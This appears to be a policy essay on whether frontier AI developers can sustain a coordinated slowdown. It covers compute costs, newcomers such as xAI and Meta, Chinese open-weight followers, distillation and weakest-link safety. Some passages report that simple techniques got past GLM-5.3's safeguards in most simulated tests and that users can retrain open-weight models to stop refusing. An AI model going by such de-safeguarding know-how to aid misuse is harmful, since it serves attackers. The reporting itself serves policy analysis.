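A law would remove most of the obstacles. Meta would have to comply whether or not Zuckerberg agreed, no company could gain an advantage by leaving, and the companies would not need to negotiate a joint limit. But developers would be relying on an outside authority, so a successful law would not show that a handful of companies can escape the small-coalition paradox by themselves.

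Anthropic's support for a law is some evidence that its September offer was sincere, since a developer that hoped to cheat would have less reason to want inspectors and penalties. The evidence is weaker because the law could also help Anthropic's market position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the company proposing the slowdown was ahead of its competitors at the time. A slowdown that applied to every developer would tend to preserve that lead.

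But Amodei's terms do not look especially protective of large companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. It is unclear whether Congress will act. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that calls for restrictions were building as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

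### Why agreement did not become a pact

Meta's refusal is not a clear example of the small-coalition paradox. The four willing developers had not agreed on any limit in September, so there was no pact for Meta to free-ride on. The split between the four and Meta resembles the near-complete coalition that several models predict, but in the race model with five teams, the four members agree to total safety.

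Free-riding could still explain why the four went no further than statements. Each would like the others to slow down first, and endorsing an essay requires no sacrifice. Google's reliance on self-improvement fits this account, as do the frequent releases from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's delay fits less well because no rival had promised anything in return. But the theory allows for a small unilateral delay if the company itself gets most of the benefit, through better security, a safer product and a better reputation with the researchers it wants to hire. Amodei says that recruits who chose Anthropic for a safety practice often lead other companies to take an interest in it.

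The law best explains why the companies announced steps separately and asked the government for joint rules, which is what their lawyers would presumably have advised. It doesn't explain why the separate steps were so small. Any of the companies could lawfully have delayed a training run without consulting anyone, and hosting evaluators needed no exemption, yet only two of the five promised to do it in response to the call. If Congress granted an exemption and the companies still made no pact, free-riding or disagreement would become much more likely explanations.

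Competition with China limits how long a slowdown could last. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a pause of several years would probably end their lead unless Chinese developers paused too. Lifland thinks that safety requires a pause of several years, and therefore a deal with China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A six-week pause would use up less than a quarter of a six-month lead, or nearly half of a three-month one. Competition with China therefore does less to explain why the companies did not agree on even six weeks, though Trump's opposition may have made that politically risky.

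Developers also disagree about the risk. Zuckerberg may be like the developer in the treaty game that values safety least and leaves unless compensated. Or he may be taking advantage of his rivals' caution, and a refusal looks the same in either case. Nobody seems to have offered Meta anything in return for joining.

Zuckerberg says every lab should spend most of its computing power on serving people, which would already take it a good part of the way towards Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research. A legal and audited version of that cap would therefore require Meta to do something close to what he already recommends. If he accepted it, his objection in September was probably to coordination between rivals, but if he refused, it would be harder to believe that he simply trusts each company to choose a safe pace.

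## xAI and Meta: how far compute costs keep new developers out

Meta, the one frontier developer that refused to support the September slowdown, had been well behind the frontier a year earlier. SpaceXAI, whose chief Elon Musk endorsed the slowdown, did not exist in any form before 2023. In the treaty games and cartel models, the number of players is fixed, but AI companies enter, drop out and sometimes come back. A pact designed for five developers may face a different number within a couple of years.

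### Why so few companies train frontier models

Developers pay most of the cost of an AI model before anyone uses it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain that a developer pays a large fixed cost to train a general model, a much smaller one to adapt it to a particular job, and relatively little for each answer it produces. A company with twice as many customers can spread the training cost over twice as much revenue. The same model can also check code, edit text and plan holidays, so a developer doesn't need a separate training run for each market.

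Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. They report that spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing about 3.1-fold a year. If that rate has continued, a leading training run costs about $3.8 billion in 2026, though developers don't publish the real figures.

A newcomer has to pay for much more than one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power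 in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some of that pays for serving customers, which took up about half of its capacity in 2025.

Chips and researchers are also scarce. Korinek and Vipra quote an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Researchers like to work where the chips and other good researchers are, so newcomers usually have to pay more to hire them away. A developer whose unreleased model is better than its rivals' models can use it to build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra think this could eventually leave one company far ahead of the rest.

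As the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. In an invented example, AI customers pay $150 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $30 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Five developers can break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples to $90 billion while the $150 billion doubles to $300 billion, only three can. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. Patient investors can also keep extra developers going at a loss for years.

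*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) appeared when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large lead over every other model. By the time the paper was revised 14 months later, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, which is a reason to be careful with predictions.

### xAI's 17 months

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released Grok-2 in August 2024. That November, Grok-2 ranked third among the leading labs' models on LMSYS, a leaderboard based on which of two models' answers users prefer. It was 50 points behind OpenAI's best model, which implies that users would have preferred the OpenAI model about 57% of the time. Korinek and Vipra concluded from this rapid rise that the frontier was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

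xAI spent a lot. Investors put in $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* reports that the company built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, in 122 days, when such projects typically take three to four years. It then doubled the cluster in 92 days. By September 2025 Colossus had about 230,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. They called it the largest fully operational cluster of its kind, leaving aside Google's networks of several data centres. The second Colossus was to be the world's first data centre to draw a full gigawatt.

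xAI did not stay near the top despite all this hardware. When it merged with SpaceX in February 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) described xAI's results up to then as mixed. The combined company was worth $1.25 trillion, which gave Musk's AI developers a far richer parent. The company later agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion.

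In July 2026 SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put it 16 points above Grok 4.3 and six points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, a measure of models' overall ability. In August, 9to5Mac reported that Grok 4.6 was one point behind Fable 5.

xAI got close to the frontier in under a year and a half, fell behind, and needed a merger and another burst of spending to return. A very rich and determined newcomer can overcome the barrier to entry, but it has to keep spending to stay near the frontier.

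### Meta's fall and return

Meta had the money from the start. In November 2024 its Llama 3.1 model was in the LMSYS top ten, 73 points behind OpenAI's best. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Mark Zuckerberg overhauled the company's AI work, invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the new effort, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Meta also poached researchers aggressively from rivals.

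Meta released no new models for a year after Llama 4. In April 2026, its rebuilt lab released its first model, Muse Spark, which scored below only three others on Artificial Analysis' index, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026). Competitors soon released better models, but Meta kept up. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that Meta's best score on a revised version of the index rose from 43 in April to 51 in July and 54 in August, when the top score was 61.

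Muse Wonder followed in October. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told the Financial Times it had reached the frontier, and that the testing firm Vals ranked it first for cybersecurity. Meta therefore took about 18 months to recover from Llama 4, almost the same time xAI took to get from its founding to third place.

Meta may still be further behind than its scores suggest. One of its employees told Axios in August that the company felt behind the leading labs, which also have stronger models that they consider too sensitive to release. But Meta can afford to keep trying. It planned $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, about twice the previous year's amount, though not all of the computing power this buys will go to its frontier lab.

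### The companies that did not make it

Many well-funded start-ups have failed to do what xAI did. Inflection was one of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023. By March 2024 Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff, in return for a licensing deal worth $650 million. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra believe the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for all three deals. Each deal removed a possible party to a future pact.

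Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in 2025, raised about $2 billion in its first funding round. That is a large sum for a new company, but it would cover only about two weeks of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. In November 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which scores 20 on the Intelligence Index. The model is small by design, so its score is a poor guide to what the company could do with a large one. Still, the company was not among the six labs that scored above 50 in July. China's Moonshot was the highest-scoring newcomer on that list, three points ahead of SpaceXAI.

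In late 2024 the top four labs on LMSYS were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, with Meta a little lower down. Although sixteen labs had surpassed the original GPT-4 by then, the same five companies still make up the American frontier two years later. Two years is a short time, but the field has changed from month to month in that period.

### Leading costs more and matching costs less

Many labs could pass GPT-4 because better training methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of building a model as good as last year's best. Few could stay at the frontier, since developers spend more each year on the best model.

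In a November 2024 talk, Korinek said the effective computing power behind AI models was growing tenfold a year, according to Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025). Effective computing power includes improvements in methods as well as additional chips. If it grows tenfold while spending grows 3.1-fold, each dollar buys about 3.2 times as much as it did a year earlier. The next table applies these rates to a model that leads the field today and costs $1 billion to train.

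| Years from now | Cost of training the leading model | Cost of matching today's leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $3.1 billion | $310 million |
| 2 | $9.5 billion | $95 million |
| 3 | $30 billion | $30 million |

After three years, the leader pays a thousand times as much as a company that only matches today's best model. The rates are from 2024 or earlier, but newer figures roughly agree. OpenAI's computing budget is still tripling each year. The cost of matching an existing model may be falling even faster than in the table. Meta said that Muse Spark needed about a tenth of the training computation of a Llama 4 model released a year earlier (VibeCodeHQ, *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab*, 2026).

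Models are also becoming cheaper to use. In early July 2026, the cheapest model to score 51 on the Intelligence Index cost $0.32 per test task. A DeepSeek model, whose name dates it to the end of July, scored 50 for about $0.03, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison discussed. Until June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored 51 or more.

The same growth rates imply a rule for how far behind the leader a developer with less computing power will be. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a developer that always has a tenth as much as the leader is one year behind. A developer with a third as much is about six months behind, and one with half as much is less than four months behind. This table applies the rule to Epoch AI's median estimates of each lab's computing power, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The scores come from Artificial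 Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

| Developer | Computing power, end of 2025 (million H100s) | Expected lag behind OpenAI | Best index score, mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | – | 59 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 2 weeks | 50 or lower |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 2 months | 60 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 3 months | 51 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 5 months | 54 |

Developers' scores don't closely track their computing power. Anthropic led with about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power, and SpaceXAI beat Meta with less than two-thirds of Meta's. Errors in the estimates may explain some of the mismatch, since Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. But better researchers can evidently overcome a computing disadvantage equivalent to a few months. A newcomer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be two years behind,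 which is much harder to make up.

As the cost of matching a given level of AI capability falls, more companies can reach that level every year. If every model above some fixed level is dangerous, a pact among today's leaders therefore covers a shrinking share of the risk. The falling cost doesn't cause this problem if only the most advanced model is dangerous, because the pact then needs to include only the few companies that can afford to train that model.

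### Counting the players

There are at least three reasonable ways to count the players, and each gives a different answer.

There are five frontier developers if we count by computing power. Epoch AI tracks these five as the largest, and they probably have far more computing power than most start-ups. But Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI computing power does not go to frontier labs, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not frontier developers, but they already have computing power, the most expensive thing a frontier developer needs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their capacity from cloud companies, and SpaceX now rents out some of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google.

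Measured by benchmark scores, the number of frontier labs depends on how close to the top score a lab must be. In mid-July 2026, two labs were within one point of the top score, three within three points, four within six and six within nine. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, China's Z AI and Meta. In early June, only two labs had been at that level.

Google was not among the top scorers in July, even though it probably had the second-largest supply of computing power. Axios reported in August that Google had lost several leading AI researchers, including its chief scientist, and had suffered setbacks with its Gemini models. By November it was back in third place. A pact that chose its members by their July scores would have left out one of the world's strongest developers.

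The most important number for a pact is how many companies could undo it by continuing development. Forlini argues that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link, so Meta's refusal could mean there is effectively no slowdown. This is true when the company that refuses is as advanced as the members. A developer six months behind needs about six months to reach the point where the others stopped, so it cannot undo a six-week delay, though it will be closer to them when the delay ends.

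So the longer a pact lasts, the more companies could undo it. The last three rows of the table are rough judgements based on how long followers and newcomers have taken to catch up.

| Way of counting | Players | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, end of 2025 | 5 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| Within nine points of the top score, July 2026 | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z AI, Meta |
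| Could undo a six-week pause | Up to 5 | The five American developers |
| Could undo a one-year pause | 7 or more | The same five, Moonshot and Z AI |
| Could undo a two-year pause | Perhaps 10 | The same seven, Amazon, Microsoft and a newcomer with backing like xAI's |

Getting the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would therefore require a pact that holds up with seven to ten players. In the standard treaty game, a pact of three achieves a much smaller share of the possible gain with ten players than with five.

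### Why a slowdown attracts newcomers

Some of those extra players would appear because of the pact. A newcomer that starts a year behind the leaders and improves exactly as fast as they do will still be a year behind after spending several billion dollars, but it would catch up in a year if the leaders stopped.

That assumes training methods keep improving during the pause. If the members stop their research as well as their large training runs, and no one else finds better methods, the newcomer can rely only on more chips. The computing power used for frontier models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate the newcomer would need about 20 months. A pact that covers research holds newcomers off for longer than one that covers only training runs, but research is much harder to check.

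A slowdown would also make entry cheaper. If members buy or rent fewer chips, outsiders can get more at lower prices. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on capabilities research would avoid much of this, because members would use the freed chips to serve customers. But the cap would not stop researchers from leaving. People who joined a lab to work on the most advanced models may not want to wait a year, and a newcomer could hire them without paying the usual premium.

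The reward for entering would rise too. A company that passes a stalled frontier would briefly have the best AI in the world to itself, whereas in an open race it might be the sixth lab to release something similar. Korinek and Vipra describe how many companies once rushed into digital platforms, each hoping to become the dominant firm and earn monopoly profits.

In the earlier example with five developers, without a pact, costs triple, revenue after running costs doubles to $300 billion, and the market has room for three developers. If a pact instead keeps the cost of being at the frontier at $30 billion a year, and revenue still doubles because customers keep finding new uses for existing models, there is room for ten. If the slowdown also holds revenue at $150 billion, the number stays at five. So a pact, like a cartel, can attract newcomers, and it is most likely to do so if the AI business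 keeps growing fast while the models stop improving.

Still, newcomers need time, and their investors have to believe that the pact will last. Nobody would start a company because Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks. Even a two-year pause may not attract investors if they expect the members to start racing again as soon as a newcomer gets close, since the newcomer would have spent billions to catch up with developers who were advancing again. The threat to resume is fairly believable because the members would want to resume anyway, but carrying it out would end the slowdown.

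The members could instead ask cloud companies not to rent large clusters to developers outside the pact. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so this could keep out a start-up. But competitors that organise a boycott of a newcomer run an even greater legal risk than those that agree to slow down. The boycott would also do little to stop Meta and SpaceXAI, which have their own data centres, or Chinese developers that can train their models in China.

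## DeepSeek and Moonshot: open-weight followers outside a pact

Chinese companies could keep training AI models through any American slowdown. Amodei's September proposal addresses them only in its last step, through agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments, and no such agreement exists. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z AI are followers, some months behind the frontier and partly reliant on the leaders' advances. Most of their models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. A pact among the American developers would have to achieve something before a follower passed them, and it could not control models that are already public.

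### What DeepSeek's R1 changed

In 2024 there was good reason to expect frontier AI developers to remain few and American, because the cost of a leading model was roughly tripling each year and the United States had restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret, but DeepSeek published its own method along with R1's weights. DeepSeek had also estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day.

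Investors overreacted, seemingly because they thought a clever outsider could now reach the frontier for very little money. The $5.6 million left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, and OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had also shown signs of catching up before R1. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, V3 had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 came out 130 days after a closed model had reached the same score. The gap seems to have grown since then. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that it was smallest around the time of R1.

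The belief that a company outside the leading group could get close to it lasted. Ten months after R1, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes the market for open models as far more crowded than the market for closed ones, which it says has four substantial providers.

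### How many months behind

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it also beat a recent version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in early November (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, TechNode, 2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max later that month and said it rivalled the best American models, but Bloomberg reported that the company was not releasing the weights.

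Scores on one index don't show how much time separates two developers, so several researchers have estimated the gap in months by finding when a closed model first did as well as a given open one. Epoch AI and Raschka each use an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April. Two other estimates cover only hacking ability. One is by Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), and the other is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

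| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Import AI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |

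The choice of tests explains much of the spread. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI included tests that are not public, so developers could not have trained their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern, with a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. CAISI belongs to a government that would like its own companies to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before it had the results.

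All these figures compare publicly available models. The leading labs have stronger unreleased models, so a follower is probably further behind the true frontier than the table shows. The time gap also grows daily until the next open release.

It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. The British institute's estimate of the gap in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap in general ability rose slightly from three months. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but such trends are based on few models and have often failed to hold.

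American companies also publish model weights. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka puts it 175 days behind the closed frontier. An American rule could bind Amazon, so the rest of this section is mostly about the Chinese developers.

### Whether followers advance by themselves

The number of months a follower trails the leaders matters less than how much of its progress comes from its own research. If the leaders slowed down, a follower that mostly copied them would slow down too, while one that did all its own research would continue at full speed.

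The main evidence of copying concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Decoder. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

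Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. According to Reuters, an unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account is neutral, because the American government was tightening controls on these companies and developers are reluctant to admit that their best work came from a rival.

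The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's test results support the accusation. K3 was close to the American models in general ability but much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. We might expect this gap if K3 had learned from Fable, because Fable's strong safeguards against hacking requests would have left K3 few useful answers to copy.

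But Moonshot's next model weakens the argument. Three months later, an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% on Moonshot's own hacking test, where K3 had scored 33%. It is hard to see how Moonshot could have copied that ability from a model that refuses such work. In Kimi's launch post, Moonshot attributes the improvement to much more post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a finished base model to do particular tasks. Moonshot may have had help with that as well, but it evidently improved a model a great deal in a few months.

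Followers also depend on American chips. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. DeepSeek says that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, but serving customers is easier than training a new model.

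A slowdown among the leaders would reduce the supply of better outputs for followers to copy, but it would not reduce the supply of chips and might make them cheaper to rent.

### How long a slowdown could last

A simple calculation shows why the share of borrowed progress matters so much. (The illustration is original and nobody has measured its main quantity.)

Suppose the members of a pact halve their speed, and a follower is *g* months behind. If a share *d* of the follower's progress depends on the members' advances, only that share slows by half, so the follower moves at 1 − d/2 of its normal speed. The members move at 1/2, so the follower gains (1 − d)/2 of a month on them every month and catches up in 2g/(1 − d) months.

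A follower six months behind the leaders catches up in 12 months if its progress is fully independent of them, in 24 months if half of its progress depends on them, and never if all of it does.

| Gap at the start | Nothing borrowed (d = 0) | Half borrowed (d = 0.5) | Three-quarters borrowed (d = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
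| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 64 months |

The pact gains only half of each period, because its members keep making progress. In 24 months at half speed they make 12 months of progress, so AI ends up 12 months behind where it would have been. A complete pause would also gain 12 months, because a follower that borrows half its progress would need that long to close a six-month gap while the frontier stood still. However much the members slow down, they gain g/(1 − d) months before a follower catches up, where g is the gap in months and d is the share of its progress that the follower borrows.

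That limits what the leaders can do alone. Amodei wanted an extra year or two. With a four-month gap, the leaders gain one year only if two-thirds of the follower's progress is borrowed, and two years only if five-sixths is. With CAISI's eight-month gap, the shares are one-third for one year and two-thirds for two.

Chip controls can lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up. If half of a follower's progress is borrowed and a chip shortage also cuts its speed by a fifth, it needs 60 months instead of 24 to close a six-month gap. If the shortage cuts its speed by a third, it moves no faster than the members and never closes the gap. Moonshot forecasts a doubling of the time between releases, which would slow it more than either of these cuts, provided each release is no bigger an advance than before.

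The formula is probably wrong about how a follower that copies the leaders behaves once it has nearly caught up. Copying is easiest for a developer that is far behind, because there is more to copy. A follower that relies on distillation might close most of the gap quickly during a slowdown, then get stuck just below the leaders because little is left to copy. That would be much better for the pact than the steady approach the formula predicts, since members have little reason to speed up if the follower cannot pass them, although they might not believe it would stay stuck.

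Members can also give followers fewer new outputs to learn from by delaying releases as well as training. But members cannot take back the models, papers and methods that are already public, so a follower could keep learning from those for some time.

On present evidence, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not independent enough to undo a slowdown of a few months, but a pact meant to last two years has to treat them as players.

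### What published weights add

A follower that keeps its weights private can still join a later agreement and change how its model behaves for every customer. It loses much of that control once it publishes the weights, because other people then have copies on their own computers. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) notes that the developer is then less able to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards. A user with a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

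Some open models need no such effort. Z AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z AI, but the government testers had similarly found that the safeguards on Moonshot's K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks.

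Every user who can remove a safeguard decides whether to keep it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could carry out a serious attack on users of a popular web browser with about $1,000 of computing power. Five companies might promise each other not to let their models do this, but there is no comparable way to get a promise from everyone who can download the model and spend $1,000. Most of them would never attack anyone, but a pact against misuse fails if a few do.

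So open weights bring back the many-player problem in its most extreme form when the risk is misuse. They bring it back much less in the race to build more advanced models, because a user who can run GLM-5.3 still can't afford to train its successor. But open weights do help other developers. According to TechInformed, the licence for Kimi K3 allows people to modify and distribute the model, and requires a separate agreement mainly from businesses that sell access to it. A company that starts from K3 skips the most expensive stage of training, and Moonshot's progress from K3 to K3.1 Pro shows how much it might then improve the model.

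Publishing weights is also good business for a follower. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to its models after other companies begin hosting K3. Moonshot has less money than the American leaders, and free weights help people find and try its models. An agreement not to publish would therefore hurt Moonshot more than Anthropic, which already keeps its weights private. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed may mean that followers become less willing to publish weights as they catch up with the leaders, but it is only one case.

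Open weights have benefits that a pact would have to give up or provide another way. Organisations can use open-weight models to find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody else maintains. Defenders with access to a closed model can also look for flaws in the months before an open model catches up with it. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders in April, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before models of similar ability became widely available.

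### Safety that adds up and safety set by the least careful

In the standard treaty game, safety is the sum of everyone's efforts, so an outsider that does nothing doesn't reduce the safety the members have produced. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a case where one person's neglect can undo everyone else's work. Each citizen of a low, round island builds a sea wall along their own wedge of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everybody, so the island is only as safe as its least careful citizen makes it. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link case. In the opposite case, best-shot, only the greatest effort counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and one hit is enough.

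AI safety includes all three kinds.

| Kind of safety | What sets the level | Effect of a careless follower |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping hacking tools from criminals | The least careful developer with a capable model | Criminals use its model |
| Finding and fixing flaws in software | The sum of everyone's work | The others' work still counts |
| Discovering how to control advanced AI | The best single result, if its finder shares it | None, and the follower can use the result |
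| Preventing accidents in training | Every developer's own risk, combined | Adds its own risk to the total |

Accidents are a mixed case. If each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 10%, and any one of them can lower it by about two points. If one of the five has a 30% chance instead, the total is 35%, and it would still be 30% if the other four eliminated their own risks. The more unequal the risks are, the more the total depends on the riskiest developer, as in a weakest-link problem. A follower adds to this risk only once its models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which is one reason a lead of several months has some value.

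For published models, the weakest link can be a past release. Even if Z AI became the most careful developer in the world next year, people would still have GLM-5.3.

In theory, a weakest-link problem is less of an obstacle to a pact than it sounds. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Alejandro Caparrós and Michael Finus, 2020) finds that identical players don't need an agreement, because any player that does less than the others lowers its own safety too and so can't free-ride. Players that differ do need one, and they can reach it only if those that want more safety compensate those that want less.

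An original calculation with the three unequal developers from the treaty game shows how this works. They value a unit of safety at 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and effort q again costs each of them q²/2, but safety now equals the lowest effort instead of the sum. Without a pact, the third developer supplies 0.5, and the other two do the same because extra effort from them would not raise safety. If each supplied 1 unit, their combined payoff would rise from 1.125 to its maximum of 1.5. But the third developer's payoff would fall from 0.125 to zero, so it would refuse. If the first paid it 0.15, it would agree, and none of the three would gain by leaving.

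The payment has to be between 0.125 and about 0.156. If the first developer had to pay more, it would do better to leave and let the second pay for a smaller improvement. So there is still some free-riding, but it is over who pays the careless developer rather than who is careful. Caparrós and Finus also find that when differences between players make a large pact stable, the pact tends to gain little, so the small-coalition paradox does not disappear.

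In the model, when extra caution is wasted, every developer drops to the level of the least careful. This matches one practice of real developers fairly well, since Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks have clauses that let them relax their rules in response to a rival's AI model. An open-weight follower can trigger these clauses without having signed a pact.

### Moonshot holds something back

Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Baptista reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from its training data and practice tasks, while keeping the model's general programming skills. The released model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for the version without these measures. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this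 frank account unusual for a model launch.

Here an outsider showed real restraint without a pact requiring it. It also suits open weights better than training a model to refuse. A user can train a model to stop refusing, but teaching it a skill it never learned takes suitable data and more computing power.

The restraint has limits. K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3 was. Moonshot's rule is also relative, like Meta's. It appears to permit any ability that another model already has, so it will allow more as the closed frontier advances.

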